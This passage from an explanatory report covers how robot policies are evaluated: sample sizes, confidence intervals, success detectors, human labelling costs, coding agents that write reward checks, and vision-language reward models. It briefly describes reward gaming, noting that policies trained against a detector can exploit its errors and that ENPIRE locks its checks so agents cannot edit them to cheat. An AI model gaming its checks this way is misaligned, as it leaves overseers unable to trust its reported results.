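[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

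where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 15 successes in 20, the interval runs from about 53% to 89%. For 10 in 20 it runs from about 30% to 70%. If those were the scores after and before a week of practice, the robot might have improved a great deal or hardly at all. Two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in ten.

A claim of improvement therefore needs a plan. Engineers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with average *m*, the number of attempts per policy is about

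*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed. A measured pace helps convert attempts to hours. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) ran 450 attempts at opening a drawer in about 11 hours, or 88 seconds each including the reset. For shirts, the table assumes that each attempt takes the full 200 seconds Physical Intelligence allowed and that a person needs another minute to lay out the next shirt.

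| True success rates | Attempts per policy | Drawer, hours for both policies | Shirt, hours for both policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 93 | 5 | 13 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 17 | 51 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 | 21 | 63 |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,320 | 113 | 335 |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also gives 356 for the second row. The lower rows matter most for a robot nearly good enough to sell. Showing that one policy fails half as often as another, one time in 20 instead of one time in 10, would take one robot nearly eight eight-hour days with shirts.

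Published experiments are much smaller. In Abuelsamen's survey, 89 of the 113 papers tested a real robot, and 19 of those did not report the number of attempts. When papers gave a count for each task or condition, the most common number was 10. *RoboLab* (2026) warns that with 10 attempts, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 attempts per task, which reduces the uncertainty to about 10 points.

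### Getting more from each attempt

One way to reduce these numbers is to start both policies from the same positions and focus the comparison on the starts where one succeeds and the other fails. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs can reveal a 20-point gap, compared with 93 attempts per policy in the table. This assumes that the policies' outcomes differ on 30% of starts, a figure that published work does not report.

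A team can also save attempts by stopping early, but the test must account for repeated checks. Suppose a team finds no clear difference after 20 attempts, adds 20 more and tests again. A difference could appear by luck at each test, so with five evenly spaced tests the 5% risk of a false alarm grows to about 14%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that allows for this. The team sets the acceptable risk and a maximum number of attempts in advance, then checks after each pair of attempts whether there is a winner or another pair is needed. This test needed up to 32% fewer attempts than the best earlier tests of its kind.

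Partial credit can reduce the number of attempts further. Abuelsamen cites a 2026 result in which establishing a difference took 80 attempts when only success or failure was recorded, but 18 with a continuous score. Success rates leave out useful information about failed attempts. In an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy served a pancake in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. Its success rate alone would make it look much like a robot that never moved. Someone has to verify each of these steps, though, so partial credit requires fewer attempts but more checking in each.

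Simulated attempts can also supplement real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops confidence intervals that use both. According to Abuelsamen, the method reduces the number of real attempts needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, but doesn't reduce it when they are unrelated.

All these calculations need adjusting if attempts influence one another. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all 8 attempts from the same starting positions. Zhou's team saw scores fall after about eight hours because the robot's motors had overheated. In both cases, many attempts shared one cause of failure.

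A standard correction shows how much this can matter. If attempts come in groups of *k*, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* attempts provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, 435 attempts are worth 150. A robot that practises without resets is especially exposed to this, since each attempt begins with whatever mess the last one left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which industrial robots do one job after another without resets, therefore recommends treating a whole run as the unit or accounting for the links between its jobs.

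### How laboratories compare policies now

Much current practice follows Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who advise engineers to write down the criterion for success beforehand, match the starting positions, and alternate the policies without telling the evaluator which is running. They recommend a written criterion because of an episode in which a robot poured ice into a sink, put the cup down and tipped it over. Three of the researchers watched, and two judged the attempt a failure and one a success.

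The most careful large application is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. The team tested whether training one policy on hundreds of tasks helps it learn a particular one. They made 50 real-world attempts for every combination of task, policy and test condition, about 1,800 in all. Evaluators arranged each scene to match an image laid over the live camera view, then ran every policy from that arrangement in random order.

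The broadly trained policies did better overall, but success rates distinguished the two approaches on only two of five long, unfamiliar real-world tasks. Scores for partial completion distinguished them on four. This fits the formula above, under which 50 attempts per policy can detect a gap of about 27 percentage points when the weaker policy succeeds half the time. The Toyota team warns of a serious risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

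The study also measured how reliable human verdicts are. Other people re-scored about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases, and with the answers to individual questions on the scoring sheet in 6.3%. Human judgement is good enough for most comparisons, but an error of two percentage points matters when the question is whether a policy succeeds 98% or 99% of the time.

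RoboArena gives up on identical conditions across laboratories. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, had evaluators at seven institutions choose their own scenes and tasks. Each evaluator ran two unnamed policies one after the other, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100 and said which was better. A statistical model then turned 612 such comparisons among seven policies into a ranking. Its simplest version gives each policy a strength θ and sets the probability that A beats B at

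1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A)).

The researchers' preferred version also accounts for task difficulty. To test the rankings, evaluators ran the other five policies on every task too, for a total of 4,284 episodes. About 100 comparisons were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from all the episodes. A conventional test, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy, came less close, but it was at a disadvantage because the full ranking came from RoboArena's own tasks. A ranking also doesn't show how often the best policy succeeds, and Abuelsamen criticises the study for omitting confidence intervals.

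All these methods need people to judge attempts and reset scenes. AutoEval automates both. For each task, Zhou and colleagues collected about 1,000 images in under ten minutes and trained a vision-language model to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" They also trained a policy on about 100 demonstrations to reset the scene. One station ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours and needed a person to step in three times. On five tasks with drawers, a toy eggplant and a cloth, AutoEval's success rates for six policies correlated at 0.94 with those from human-run tests.

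In a closer check of 50 attempts with the eggplant, the system wrongly marked three as successes, and the researchers traced these errors to failed resets. An eggplant left in the sink by the last attempt looks just like one the policy put there. The tasks are also well suited to checking by camera, since a single picture usually shows whether a drawer is open. Zhou and colleagues list judging success from a partial view as an open problem for robots that move around a room.

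### Why practice needs both kinds of check

In a self-training loop, the score given to each attempt determines what the policy learns. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying quality, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the reward model's accuracy and the policy's final performance. But a high reward does not show that the loop is working, because the reward may be wrong and the sample may be small.

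A policy can appear to improve through luck alone. Suppose practice produces ten versions of a policy, all with a true success rate of 50%, and engineers test each one 20 times and keep the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 67%. Fresh tests of the chosen version would reveal the error. Without them, the engineers would begin the next round of practice believing that the policy had improved when it had not.

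Errors in the detector make a real improvement harder to see. If a detector misses a share *a* of successes and passes a share *b* of failures, a policy with true success rate *p* gets a measured rate of

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If a checker marks 5% of successes as failures (*a*) and 20% of failures as successes (*b*), policies with true success rates of 90% and 95% will appear to succeed 87.5% and 91.25% of the time. Telling them apart then takes about 1,060 attempts per policy instead of 435.

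That calculation assumes the detector is equally reliable for both policies. Training a policy against the detector can break this assumption by producing more of the failures the detector passes. Suppose the true success rate falls from 80% to 75% while *b* rises from 20% to 60%. The measured rate then rises from 80% to about 86%, and more attempts would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong answer. Abuelsamen therefore advises judging a policy with a measure it never trained on.

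For the folding robot, this could mean practising with an automatic detector and having people score a separate test. A test large enough to distinguish success rates of 90% and 95% would add 435 attempts to the 600 in each of Physical Intelligence's practice rounds.

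## How far do hand-built checks and human labels take a robot?

People can score a thousand folded shirts by hand. The first robots to practise on a large scale needed tens or hundreds of times as many attempts, so their engineers had them pick things up, a task that sensors could score.

### Grasping comes with its own test

A robot can check a grasp by whether the gripper's fingers have closed all the way, or by whether the object is still where it lay. Neither check takes much equipment. In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2016), a robot grabbed at objects on a table for 700 hours. After each try the arm rose, and a force sensor in the gripper showed whether it was holding anything. This produced 50,000 scored attempts without a person judging any of them. Using a network trained on these attempts, the robot picked up new objects about two times in three.

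In the same year Levine, Pastor and colleagues, in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, ran up to 14 arms at Google for two months and collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts. They checked each grasp by measuring the gap between the closed fingers, but this method misses thin objects. The robot therefore also photographed the bin before and after dropping anything it was holding. If the pictures differed, the grasp had worked. The trained system failed on about 18% of its first 30 picks, compared with 34% for a version that looked only once before reaching.

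*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) applied reinforcement learning to the same problem. The robot received a reward of 1 for ending an episode with an object in its raised gripper and a small penalty for each step. The system again checked for success by comparing pictures. After more than 580,000 real grasps on seven robots, the policy picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. It also learned to push crowded blocks apart before reaching for one, although nobody had defined or rewarded that behavior.

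The check could be so simple because it ignored which object the robot had picked up and whether the grip had damaged it. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) covered twelve tasks, such as lifting one particular kind of object or placing it in a chosen spot. The gap between a robot's fingers doesn't show whether it is holding a carrot or a bottle, so the researchers trained success detectors on images that people had labelled for the tasks. One attempt could then count for several tasks, since a robot that tried to lift a carrot but lifted a bottle had failed at one task and succeeded at another. Seven robots practised for 9,600 hours in total. Building on that experience, they could learn to cover objects with a towel in less than a day of further practice. But this method again required human labelling, and each new kind of task needed more of it.

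### A few minutes of labelling for each task

*HIL-SERL* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a learned detector for much more delicate work, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, flipping an object in a pan, and assembling parts of a motherboard and an IKEA shelf. For each task, an operator spends about five minutes steering the arm through successes and failures to collect roughly 200 images of the finished state and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier learns to tell the two apart, and the operator adds images of cases it misclassifies. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

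During practice, the classifier supplies the reward. The operator stays beside the robot and takes over when it gets stuck, and these corrections become further training examples. The robot needs less help as its policy improves. It reached near-perfect success on most tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours, far less than the months of practice behind QT-Opt, though each policy learned only one narrow task.

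Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL-100* that such experiments used short tasks and often restricted how the wrist could turn. The restrictions make practice safer and faster. They probably make checking easier too, because the finished state nearly always appears in the same part of the picture.

### Coding agents that write the check

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) handed most of the remaining engineering to coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. A person records a few minutes of successes and failures, then states how fast the check must be and what precision and recall it must reach. Precision is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that the check passes.

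The agent writes a program that returns 1 or 0 and tries it on the recordings. People assess the result and ask for changes. For the zip-tie check described below, the team also set aside labelled snapshots as a test. The agent could study its errors on them but could not train on them or change how the score worked. The agent also writes a routine that resets the scene, usually to the moment just before the hardest step. The arm's movement is limited, and crossing a limit ends the attempt as a failure. Once all this is set up, the agents can use the check but cannot edit it, which prevents the most obvious way of cheating to get a high score.

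For pin insertion, the robot has to push a pin into a hole 4 millimetres wide, and the reward is 1 only if the pin is fully in and stays there. The agent's check combines the tip's alignment with the hole in the image, the pin's depth according to the arm's joint positions, and the contact force. A pin resting on the rim of the hole might pass on alignment, but the depth measurement would show that it hadn't gone in.

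The zip-tie check uses only cameras. The program crops the pictures, marks which pixels belong to the strap and which to the head, and tests whether the strap passes through the head. It uses two camera views to prevent false positives, since a strap lying behind the head can look threaded from one side. The test takes less than 150 milliseconds. It covers only fastening, but the zip-tie task in the main results is cutting off the tail with cutters, so the check doesn't show how well a program can judge a cut.

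Once the check and the reset work, the agents improve the policy on their own. They read logs and research papers, change the training code, run the robot and look at the results. For pin insertion, the target was 50 successes in a row. In one run, the most useful idea, a penalty for straying from demonstrated movements, added 10.8 percentage points to the success rate.

Xiao and colleagues ran this process on up to eight stations, each with two arms and its own agent. The agents shared code and copied one another's improvements. In Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, one station took about five hours to reach a full score and eight took about two. For the pins, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight stations were therefore a little over twice as fast as one. Agents in the larger team spent more time reading each other's work,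 and each robot stood idle for longer.

ENPIRE's headline result is a 99% success rate on tasks including Push-T, pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. This is the chance of finishing within one rollout that allows eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would finish 99% of rollouts within eight tries, because

1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99.

The real tries are not independent, since the robot sees what went wrong and can correct it. Xiao and colleagues argue that a useful robot needs to be able to recover this way. That is reasonable when the robot can try again, as when a pin misses its hole, but not when the mistake can't be undone, as when it drops a glass.

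Retries also make the results depend more on the check's accuracy. Suppose the check wrongly passed 5% of failed tries, and each pass ended the rollout. With a 44% chance of success per try, about 6% of rollouts would end in a false success, but the measured success rate would still be above 99%.

An automatic check did not guarantee progress either. Three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, tried to solve Push-T by writing control programs, without training a neural network. Success depended on the position of a block on a table, which is about as easy to verify as a physical outcome can be. All three agents succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to friction, contact and movements that vary between trials and between robots. For the later tasks, they encouraged the agents to combine hand-written control with trained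 networks.

### A person with a key to press

The alternative to writing a check is to have a person judge success. Lei and colleagues did this for nearly all the tasks in RL-100, which include pouring, folding a towel, juicing oranges and folding a cardboard box. When the robot completes the task, a supervisor presses a key, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An episode that runs out of time gets 0. The software subtracts small amounts for slow and jerky movement, which it measures automatically. Only Push-T has a fully computed reward, which depends mainly on how far the block is from its target position and angle.

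Training starts with imitation. The robot then makes a batch of attempts, the supervisor scores them, and the policy trains on everything collected so far. The algorithm limits how much each update can change the policy, and an update goes ahead only if a calculation on recorded data predicts an improvement. After several rounds, the policy learns from fresh attempts in a shorter stage, mainly to remove rare failures.

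| Stage | Average attempts per task | Average success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 115 demonstrations | 68% |
| Training on stored attempts | 566 | 92% |
| Training on fresh attempts | 434 | 100% |

The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes. Most tasks were tested 50 or 100 times, and 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 93% by the Wilson interval. For the towel policy, which succeeded 250 times out of 250, the lower limit is about 98.5%. In Push-T, the robot completed 20 attempts in the time that the person who recorded the demonstrations needed for 17. The juicing robot also served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

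About a thousand verdicts per task were enough for excellent results on a fixed task, but changing the task can require more. With a new container, the pouring policy succeeded only 60% of the time after one to three hours of extra training.

### One verdict, thousands of movements

RECAP, the method that Physical Intelligence used for its laundry tasks, applies the same kind of label to a large VLA and to chores that last for minutes. A person's verdict on the episode determines the reward *r*ₜ at each step *t*:

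- 0 at the last step of a success
- −*C* at the last step of a failure, where *C* is a large constant
- −1 at every other step.

The total reward for a successful episode is minus the number of steps before it ends, so a faster success scores higher. A failure scores far lower than any success.

This single verdict has to guide thousands of movements. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter, the handled basket of an espresso machine, at a bad angle. The robot fails only later, when it cannot insert the portafilter, but the mistake was in the grasp. RECAP therefore trains a second network, the value function, to predict the remaining reward from the camera images and the instruction. In effect, this network estimates how many steps remain, and it gives a very low value when failure looks likely. It is trained on moments from past episodes, each paired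 with what happened afterwards.

Amin and colleagues built this network on a small vision-language model. The network learns from human labels, so RECAP still needs people to decide which episodes succeeded.

The value function makes it possible to score a short stretch of movement by its advantage, which is how much better things went than expected. If *V*(*o*ₜ) is the predicted value of what the robot observes at step *t*, the advantage over *N* steps is

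*A* = *r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + *V*(*o*ₜ₊ₙ) − *V*(*o*ₜ),

where the subscript *n* stands for *N*. Suppose the network predicts 400 more steps before a grasp and 300 after it, and the grasp takes 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If a bad grasp left 450 steps to go, the advantage would be −100.

Each stretch of movement then gets a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether *A* exceeds a threshold set for the task. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded movements, bad ones included, with this label as part of its input. When the robot works, it always receives the positive label, which steers it towards movements that went better than expected. In symbols, the new policy chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

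π₀(*a*|*o*) · [π₀(*a*|positive, *o*) / π₀(*a*|*o*)]^β,

where π₀ is the mixture of behaviours in the data. With β = 1 this is simply the behaviour that carried the positive label, and a larger β exaggerates the preference. The mathematics guarantees an improvement over π₀ if the advantages are right, but they can only be as good as the verdicts and the value function.

People also take over from the robot in some episodes, and training marks all their movements as positive. Amin and colleagues found these corrections useful for fixing large mistakes, but warn that taking over disrupts an episode and does little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

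Two rounds of 300 uncorrected attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts raised successes per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones in each round. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. For espresso and the eleven kinds of laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates ended above 90% on every task except the mixed laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded clothes in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours.

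These gains evidently depend on how the training uses each label, as well as on who gives it. When Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same data with two established algorithms, both policies completed far fewer folds per hour. They also say that the system is not fully autonomous, since people still provide the labels, corrections and resets.

### What came after RECAP

Physical Intelligence has since released two systems that use human verdicts differently. The first, described in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues), leaves the large VLA unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its movements during the hardest few seconds of a task. A person marks each episode as a success or failure. During practice the person also decides when the small network should take control, though a final stage of training can teach the VLA to make that decision.

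*RL Token* (2026) covers four tasks, each of which took 400 to 1,000 practice episodes after 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations. On a difficult screw insertion, success rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, HIL-SERL's algorithm did not produce a good policy with the same amount of practice, because it chose one tiny movement at a time and received a reward only after hundreds of them. Both methods had the same kind of task and the same amount of data, so the lack of a verdict on success cannot explain the difference.

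In the Ethernet task, resets and other overhead took up most of the training time. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that training took two hours, but the robot was practising for only 15 minutes of that. Removing the human label from such a session would save very little time unless putting the cable back were also automated.

The later system, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), gets more use out of each label. It is one general policy trained on demonstrations, failures and the attempts that RECAP's specialists had made during practice. People scored the quality of episodes from 1 to 5 and marked the parts that contained mistakes. The policy receives these labels during training, and on the job its instructions always specify quality 5 and no mistakes.

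Without further training on any one task, π0.7 matched the specialists on espresso, boxes and laundry, and completed more boxes and mixed laundry per hour. It did worse when the researchers withheld either the robots' own attempts or the information about quality. Old verdicts can therefore help a new policy, so the work of producing them can benefit several generations of robots. But π0.7 got much of this skill from policies that had already practised these tasks, so the result does not show that it could master a chore no earlier policy had practised without new verdicts.

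An attempt to use RECAP outside Physical Intelligence was less successful. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) used it to teach a humanoid to move bags of crisps from a trolley to a shelf in a replica supermarket. The robot succeeded in 16 of 50 tests after imitation, 21 after one round of practice and 11 after a second. The rise could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that success then fell because the robot's own attempts crowded out the demonstrations. They had only 116 such attempts over both rounds, far fewer than Physical Intelligence used.

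The definition of success caused a separate problem. An attempt counted as successful once the bag was on the shelf, so the value function rated that moment above any position on the way back to the trolley, and training discouraged the robot from returning. Before practice it had once restocked four bags in a row, but afterwards it never restocked more than one without someone resetting it. Even accurate verdicts could train the robot to stop too early, because the definition of success didn't include returning for the next bag.

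### What the human work costs

These methods divide the human work differently. The table leaves out the engineers' general work on the robots and algorithms.

| Method | Human work once per task | Human work during practice | Practice per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | About 1,200 labelled images, 20–30 demonstrations | Corrections when the robot gets stuck | Usually 1–2.5 hours |
| ENPIRE | A few minutes of recordings, requirements, feedback on the check and reset | None in normal running | About 40 minutes to 5 hours for two tasks |
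| RL-100 | About 115 demonstrations | A verdict on nearly every attempt | About 1,000 attempts, 12 hours |
| RECAP | Demonstrations | Verdicts, some corrections, resets | 600 attempts for T-shirts and shorts, 1,920 for boxes |
| RL Token | 1–10 hours of demonstrations | Verdicts, choice of when to hand over control | 400–1,000 attempts |

If setting up a task takes *s* hours and each of *n* attempts needs *h* hours of someone's attention, then *K* tasks need

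*K*(*s* + *nh*)

hours of human work. A keypress takes a second, so *h* consists almost entirely of watching and resetting. RL-100's attempts lasted about 44 seconds on average. If the supervisor watched each one to the end and then spent a minute on the reset, a thousand attempts would take about 29 hours. An engineer who spent two full days building an automatic check and reset would recover that time after roughly 560 attempts. With a check but no automatic reset, it would take far longer to break even, and the person would have to stay in the room anyway.

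A hundred tasks at 29 hours each would take about 2,900 hours, or around a year and a half of one person's work. A robotics company can easily afford that, so human labelling is not a serious obstacle to a robot with a fixed list of jobs. Such robots suit factories and cafés, where the same task comes up thousands of times and the set-up time per repetition soon becomes negligible.

If a robot had to practise a hundred chores separately in each of a hundred kinds of home, the total practice time would rise to 290,000 hours. A policy that generalises well would need much less, and π0.7 is some evidence that policies can share experience between tasks and robots. An automatic check written for one camera position and one type of zip tie may also fail with another. Every change then requires new recordings and another round of human feedback, even when a coding agent does the programming.

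Customers may also take on more of this work. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let outside users upload data and adapt its models to their own robots. A warehouse that wants its robot to improve by practising can pay someone to judge a thousand attempts at packing the same box. A family that asks for a different chore every evening is unlikely to do that for each one, and engineers won't have written checks for most of those chores.

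## Can a model that watches the video judge success?

A family that gives its robot a new chore every evening would need a success detector that works from the instruction and a video of the attempt, without new labels or code for each chore. Vision-language models accept this input, and robotics teams already use their verdicts as rewards. The best models of late 2026 give correct verdicts more than 90% of the time on one low-cost arm, but only about 80% of the time on a wider mix of robots, camera views and chores.

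### From example images to questions

The first learned success detectors covered one task each, so every new task needed new examples and more labelling. In 2018 Fu, Singh and colleagues introduced VICE, which replaced the hand-written reward with a classifier trained on examples of the finished task. In 2019 Singh and colleagues applied the idea to camera images, with robots that shelved books and draped cloth.

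Du and colleagues wanted one model to handle instructions missing from its training data, so in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) they phrased the success check as a question about a video, such as "Did the robot put the cup on the shelf?"

GVL, which Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores each moment of an attempt using a general model with no extra training. It shuffles the frames of a video and prompts the model to estimate how complete the task is in each one. Without the shuffling, the model could just give later frames higher scores. If the scores for a successful attempt still rise with the true order of the frames, the model has probably recognised the steps of the task.

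### Making failures out of successes

A model needs examples of both success and failure to learn the difference, but robot datasets contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot, consists of demonstrations. A model trained on these alone could get a perfect training score by labeling every video a success.

Lee and colleagues therefore created examples of failure in two ways. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. In one example, a robot puts a pepper into a pot on the stove. The same video shows partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper, and no success if the instruction is to clean the pot. Language models wrote the new instructions, and an automatic check discarded any that did not fit the video. The other method cuts a successful video short, so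 that the robot appears to stop before finishing.

ReWiND (Jiahui Zhang, Yusen Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays part of a successful video backwards. A robot that has just put a cup on a shelf then seems to take it off again, and the progress labels fall as it does. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines rewinding with comparisons between episodes. The model learns that a demonstration is better than a failed attempt at the same task, so nobody has to decide how bad the failure was.

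Training on manufactured failures greatly reduces error. On a scale from 1 to 5, Lee and colleagues' smaller model had a mean error of 0.845 when trained on failures made by both methods, 1.075 without the clipped videos, and 1.450 without any manufactured failures. In the last case, the training data still included real failures from RoboArena, the multi-laboratory policy comparison. These were enough for the model to judge other RoboArena videos well, but they all came from one type of robot, and the model did much worse on the rest of the test videos.

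The weakness of these methods is that a relabelled video shows the robot competently doing something other than what the new instruction asks. Real failures are often less obvious, such as a peg stopping just short of its hole or the gripper letting go slightly too early. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, warn that a detector can do well on manufactured failures by recognising traces of how they were made.

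### Scoring progress

Many of these models output a progress score instead of a yes or no. Lee and colleagues trained reward models to predict success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five steps, then used each to train policies on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with either kind of progress score did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's success check. Policies trained with the learned yes-or-no reward did clearly worse.

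The simulator's output was also a yes or no, so that format works well when the answer is correct. Progress scores probably help because they make a model's mistakes less harmful. A model that scores a near-success as 4 instead of 5 still ranks it above a hopeless attempt, but a model limited to yes or no may score both the same.

Progress is easy to label in a successful demonstration if we assume that it rises steadily. Frame *t* of a video with *T* frames then gets the label *t*/*T*. This is crude, because the label keeps rising even if the robot stands still for ten seconds. Recordings also tend to continue after the task is done. Liang and colleagues watched ten videos from each dataset to find the usual finishing point, which was typically 80% to 95% of the way through.

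There is no such rule for a failed attempt. If a robot folds both sleeves of a T-shirt, then drops the shirt on the floor and picks it up crumpled, its progress rose and then fell, but it is unclear by how much. If it neatly folds the wrong shirt, someone has to decide whether that counts as no progress or near completion. Zhang and colleagues add that progress depends on what happened earlier, so one picture may not be enough to judge it. For example, a spoon in a pot looks the same on the first stir as on the third.

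*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests models on these cases, using 2,792 episodes from 35 two-armed tasks. In some episodes, the robot makes an error and then ignores it, fixes it, or tries and fails to fix it. Models that tracked forward progress well could still respond poorly when the robot undid its work, and even strong models had trouble recognising a successful recovery. In one example, the score rose while the video played in reverse. A robot that practised with such scores might learn to carry on after a mistake instead of correcting it.

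### A five-point judge on real robots

RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, is one of the most thoroughly tested of these reward models. It scores the final state of an episode on a five-point scale:

- 1: no change relevant to the goal
- 2: a small but insufficient change
- 3: good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are missing
- 4: one minor requirement is missing
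- 5: every requirement is met.

A shirt folded in the right corner with one crooked edge would probably get a 4. The scale doesn't measure time, so a score wouldn't show whether the robot met the 200-second limit in Physical Intelligence's laundry task.

The team trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, on about 45,000 scored episodes. The larger version has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 other episodes from 14 types of robot. The test's task descriptions did not appear in the training data, and a person checked every label. The team measured each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

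| Model | Mean error | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.100 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.158 | 1.592 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 0.211 | 1.366 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 0.283 | 1.789 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 0.300 | 2.070 |

Training on robot episodes clearly helped on this test, since the same 8-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.892 beforehand. But these errors are averages, and results differed widely between datasets. All five models in the table did worst on the same dataset, in which two arms reach for a towel and unfold it, with errors above 1.2. This suggests that such models may judge laundry tasks poorly, though the dataset contributed only 71 test episodes.

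GPT-5 mini came second, but the test may have favoured its judgements. It had helped to create and filter the manufactured failures, and the people who checked the test labels could see its explanation for each one. However, it also beat the larger GPT-5 on RoboArena, where the scores originally came from human evaluators.

Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, enough for at least 85 attempts. They compared three sources of reward and tested each resulting policy 20 times on its task.

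| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gains with RoboReward are too large to be explained by chance in testing. The gap between RoboReward and the human reward on the monkey task is less certain, because 20 trials are too few to reliably distinguish 15 successes from 10. The difference between the two models on that task is clearer, because Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained to reason about robots, produced almost no improvement.

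Some of Gemini's mistakes would be obvious to a person. In one episode the gripper slipped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. When the researchers prompted it to describe the video, its response had the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. It gave only 2 to another episode, in which the drawer did open. It also gave full marks when the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. It could recognise the objects, but could not reliably determine whether the robot had completed the decisive step.

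### Learning from comparisons

Robometer, released in March 2026, uses far more data, including failures that nobody has scored. Liang and colleagues assembled just over a million episodes from 21 kinds of robot and from videos of people, and trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on them. Training minimises the sum of three losses, which are measures of error:

*L* = *L*_comparison + *L*_progress + *L*_success.

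For the comparison loss, the model receives an instruction and two videos and estimates the probability *q* that the first carries out the instruction better. The loss is −log *q* if the first video is better and −log(1 − *q*) if the second is, so it is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length to tell which is better.

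The progress loss compares the model's estimate at each frame with the label *t*/*T*, using ten levels between 0 and 1. For the success loss, the model estimates at each frame whether the task is finished, and the correct answer is yes only at the end. Unscored failures have no progress labels, so the model learns from them through the comparisons.

To find out what the comparisons added, the researchers trained versions without them and tested all versions on new footage from three universities. Their main measure was Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of episodes of differing quality that the model ranks correctly, minus the share it ranks the wrong way round. With progress labels alone, τ was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed episodes raised it to 0.64. Without ties, 0.64 would mean the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly. The two RoboReward models scored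 0.50 and 0.47 on the same footage, and GVL scored 0.19.

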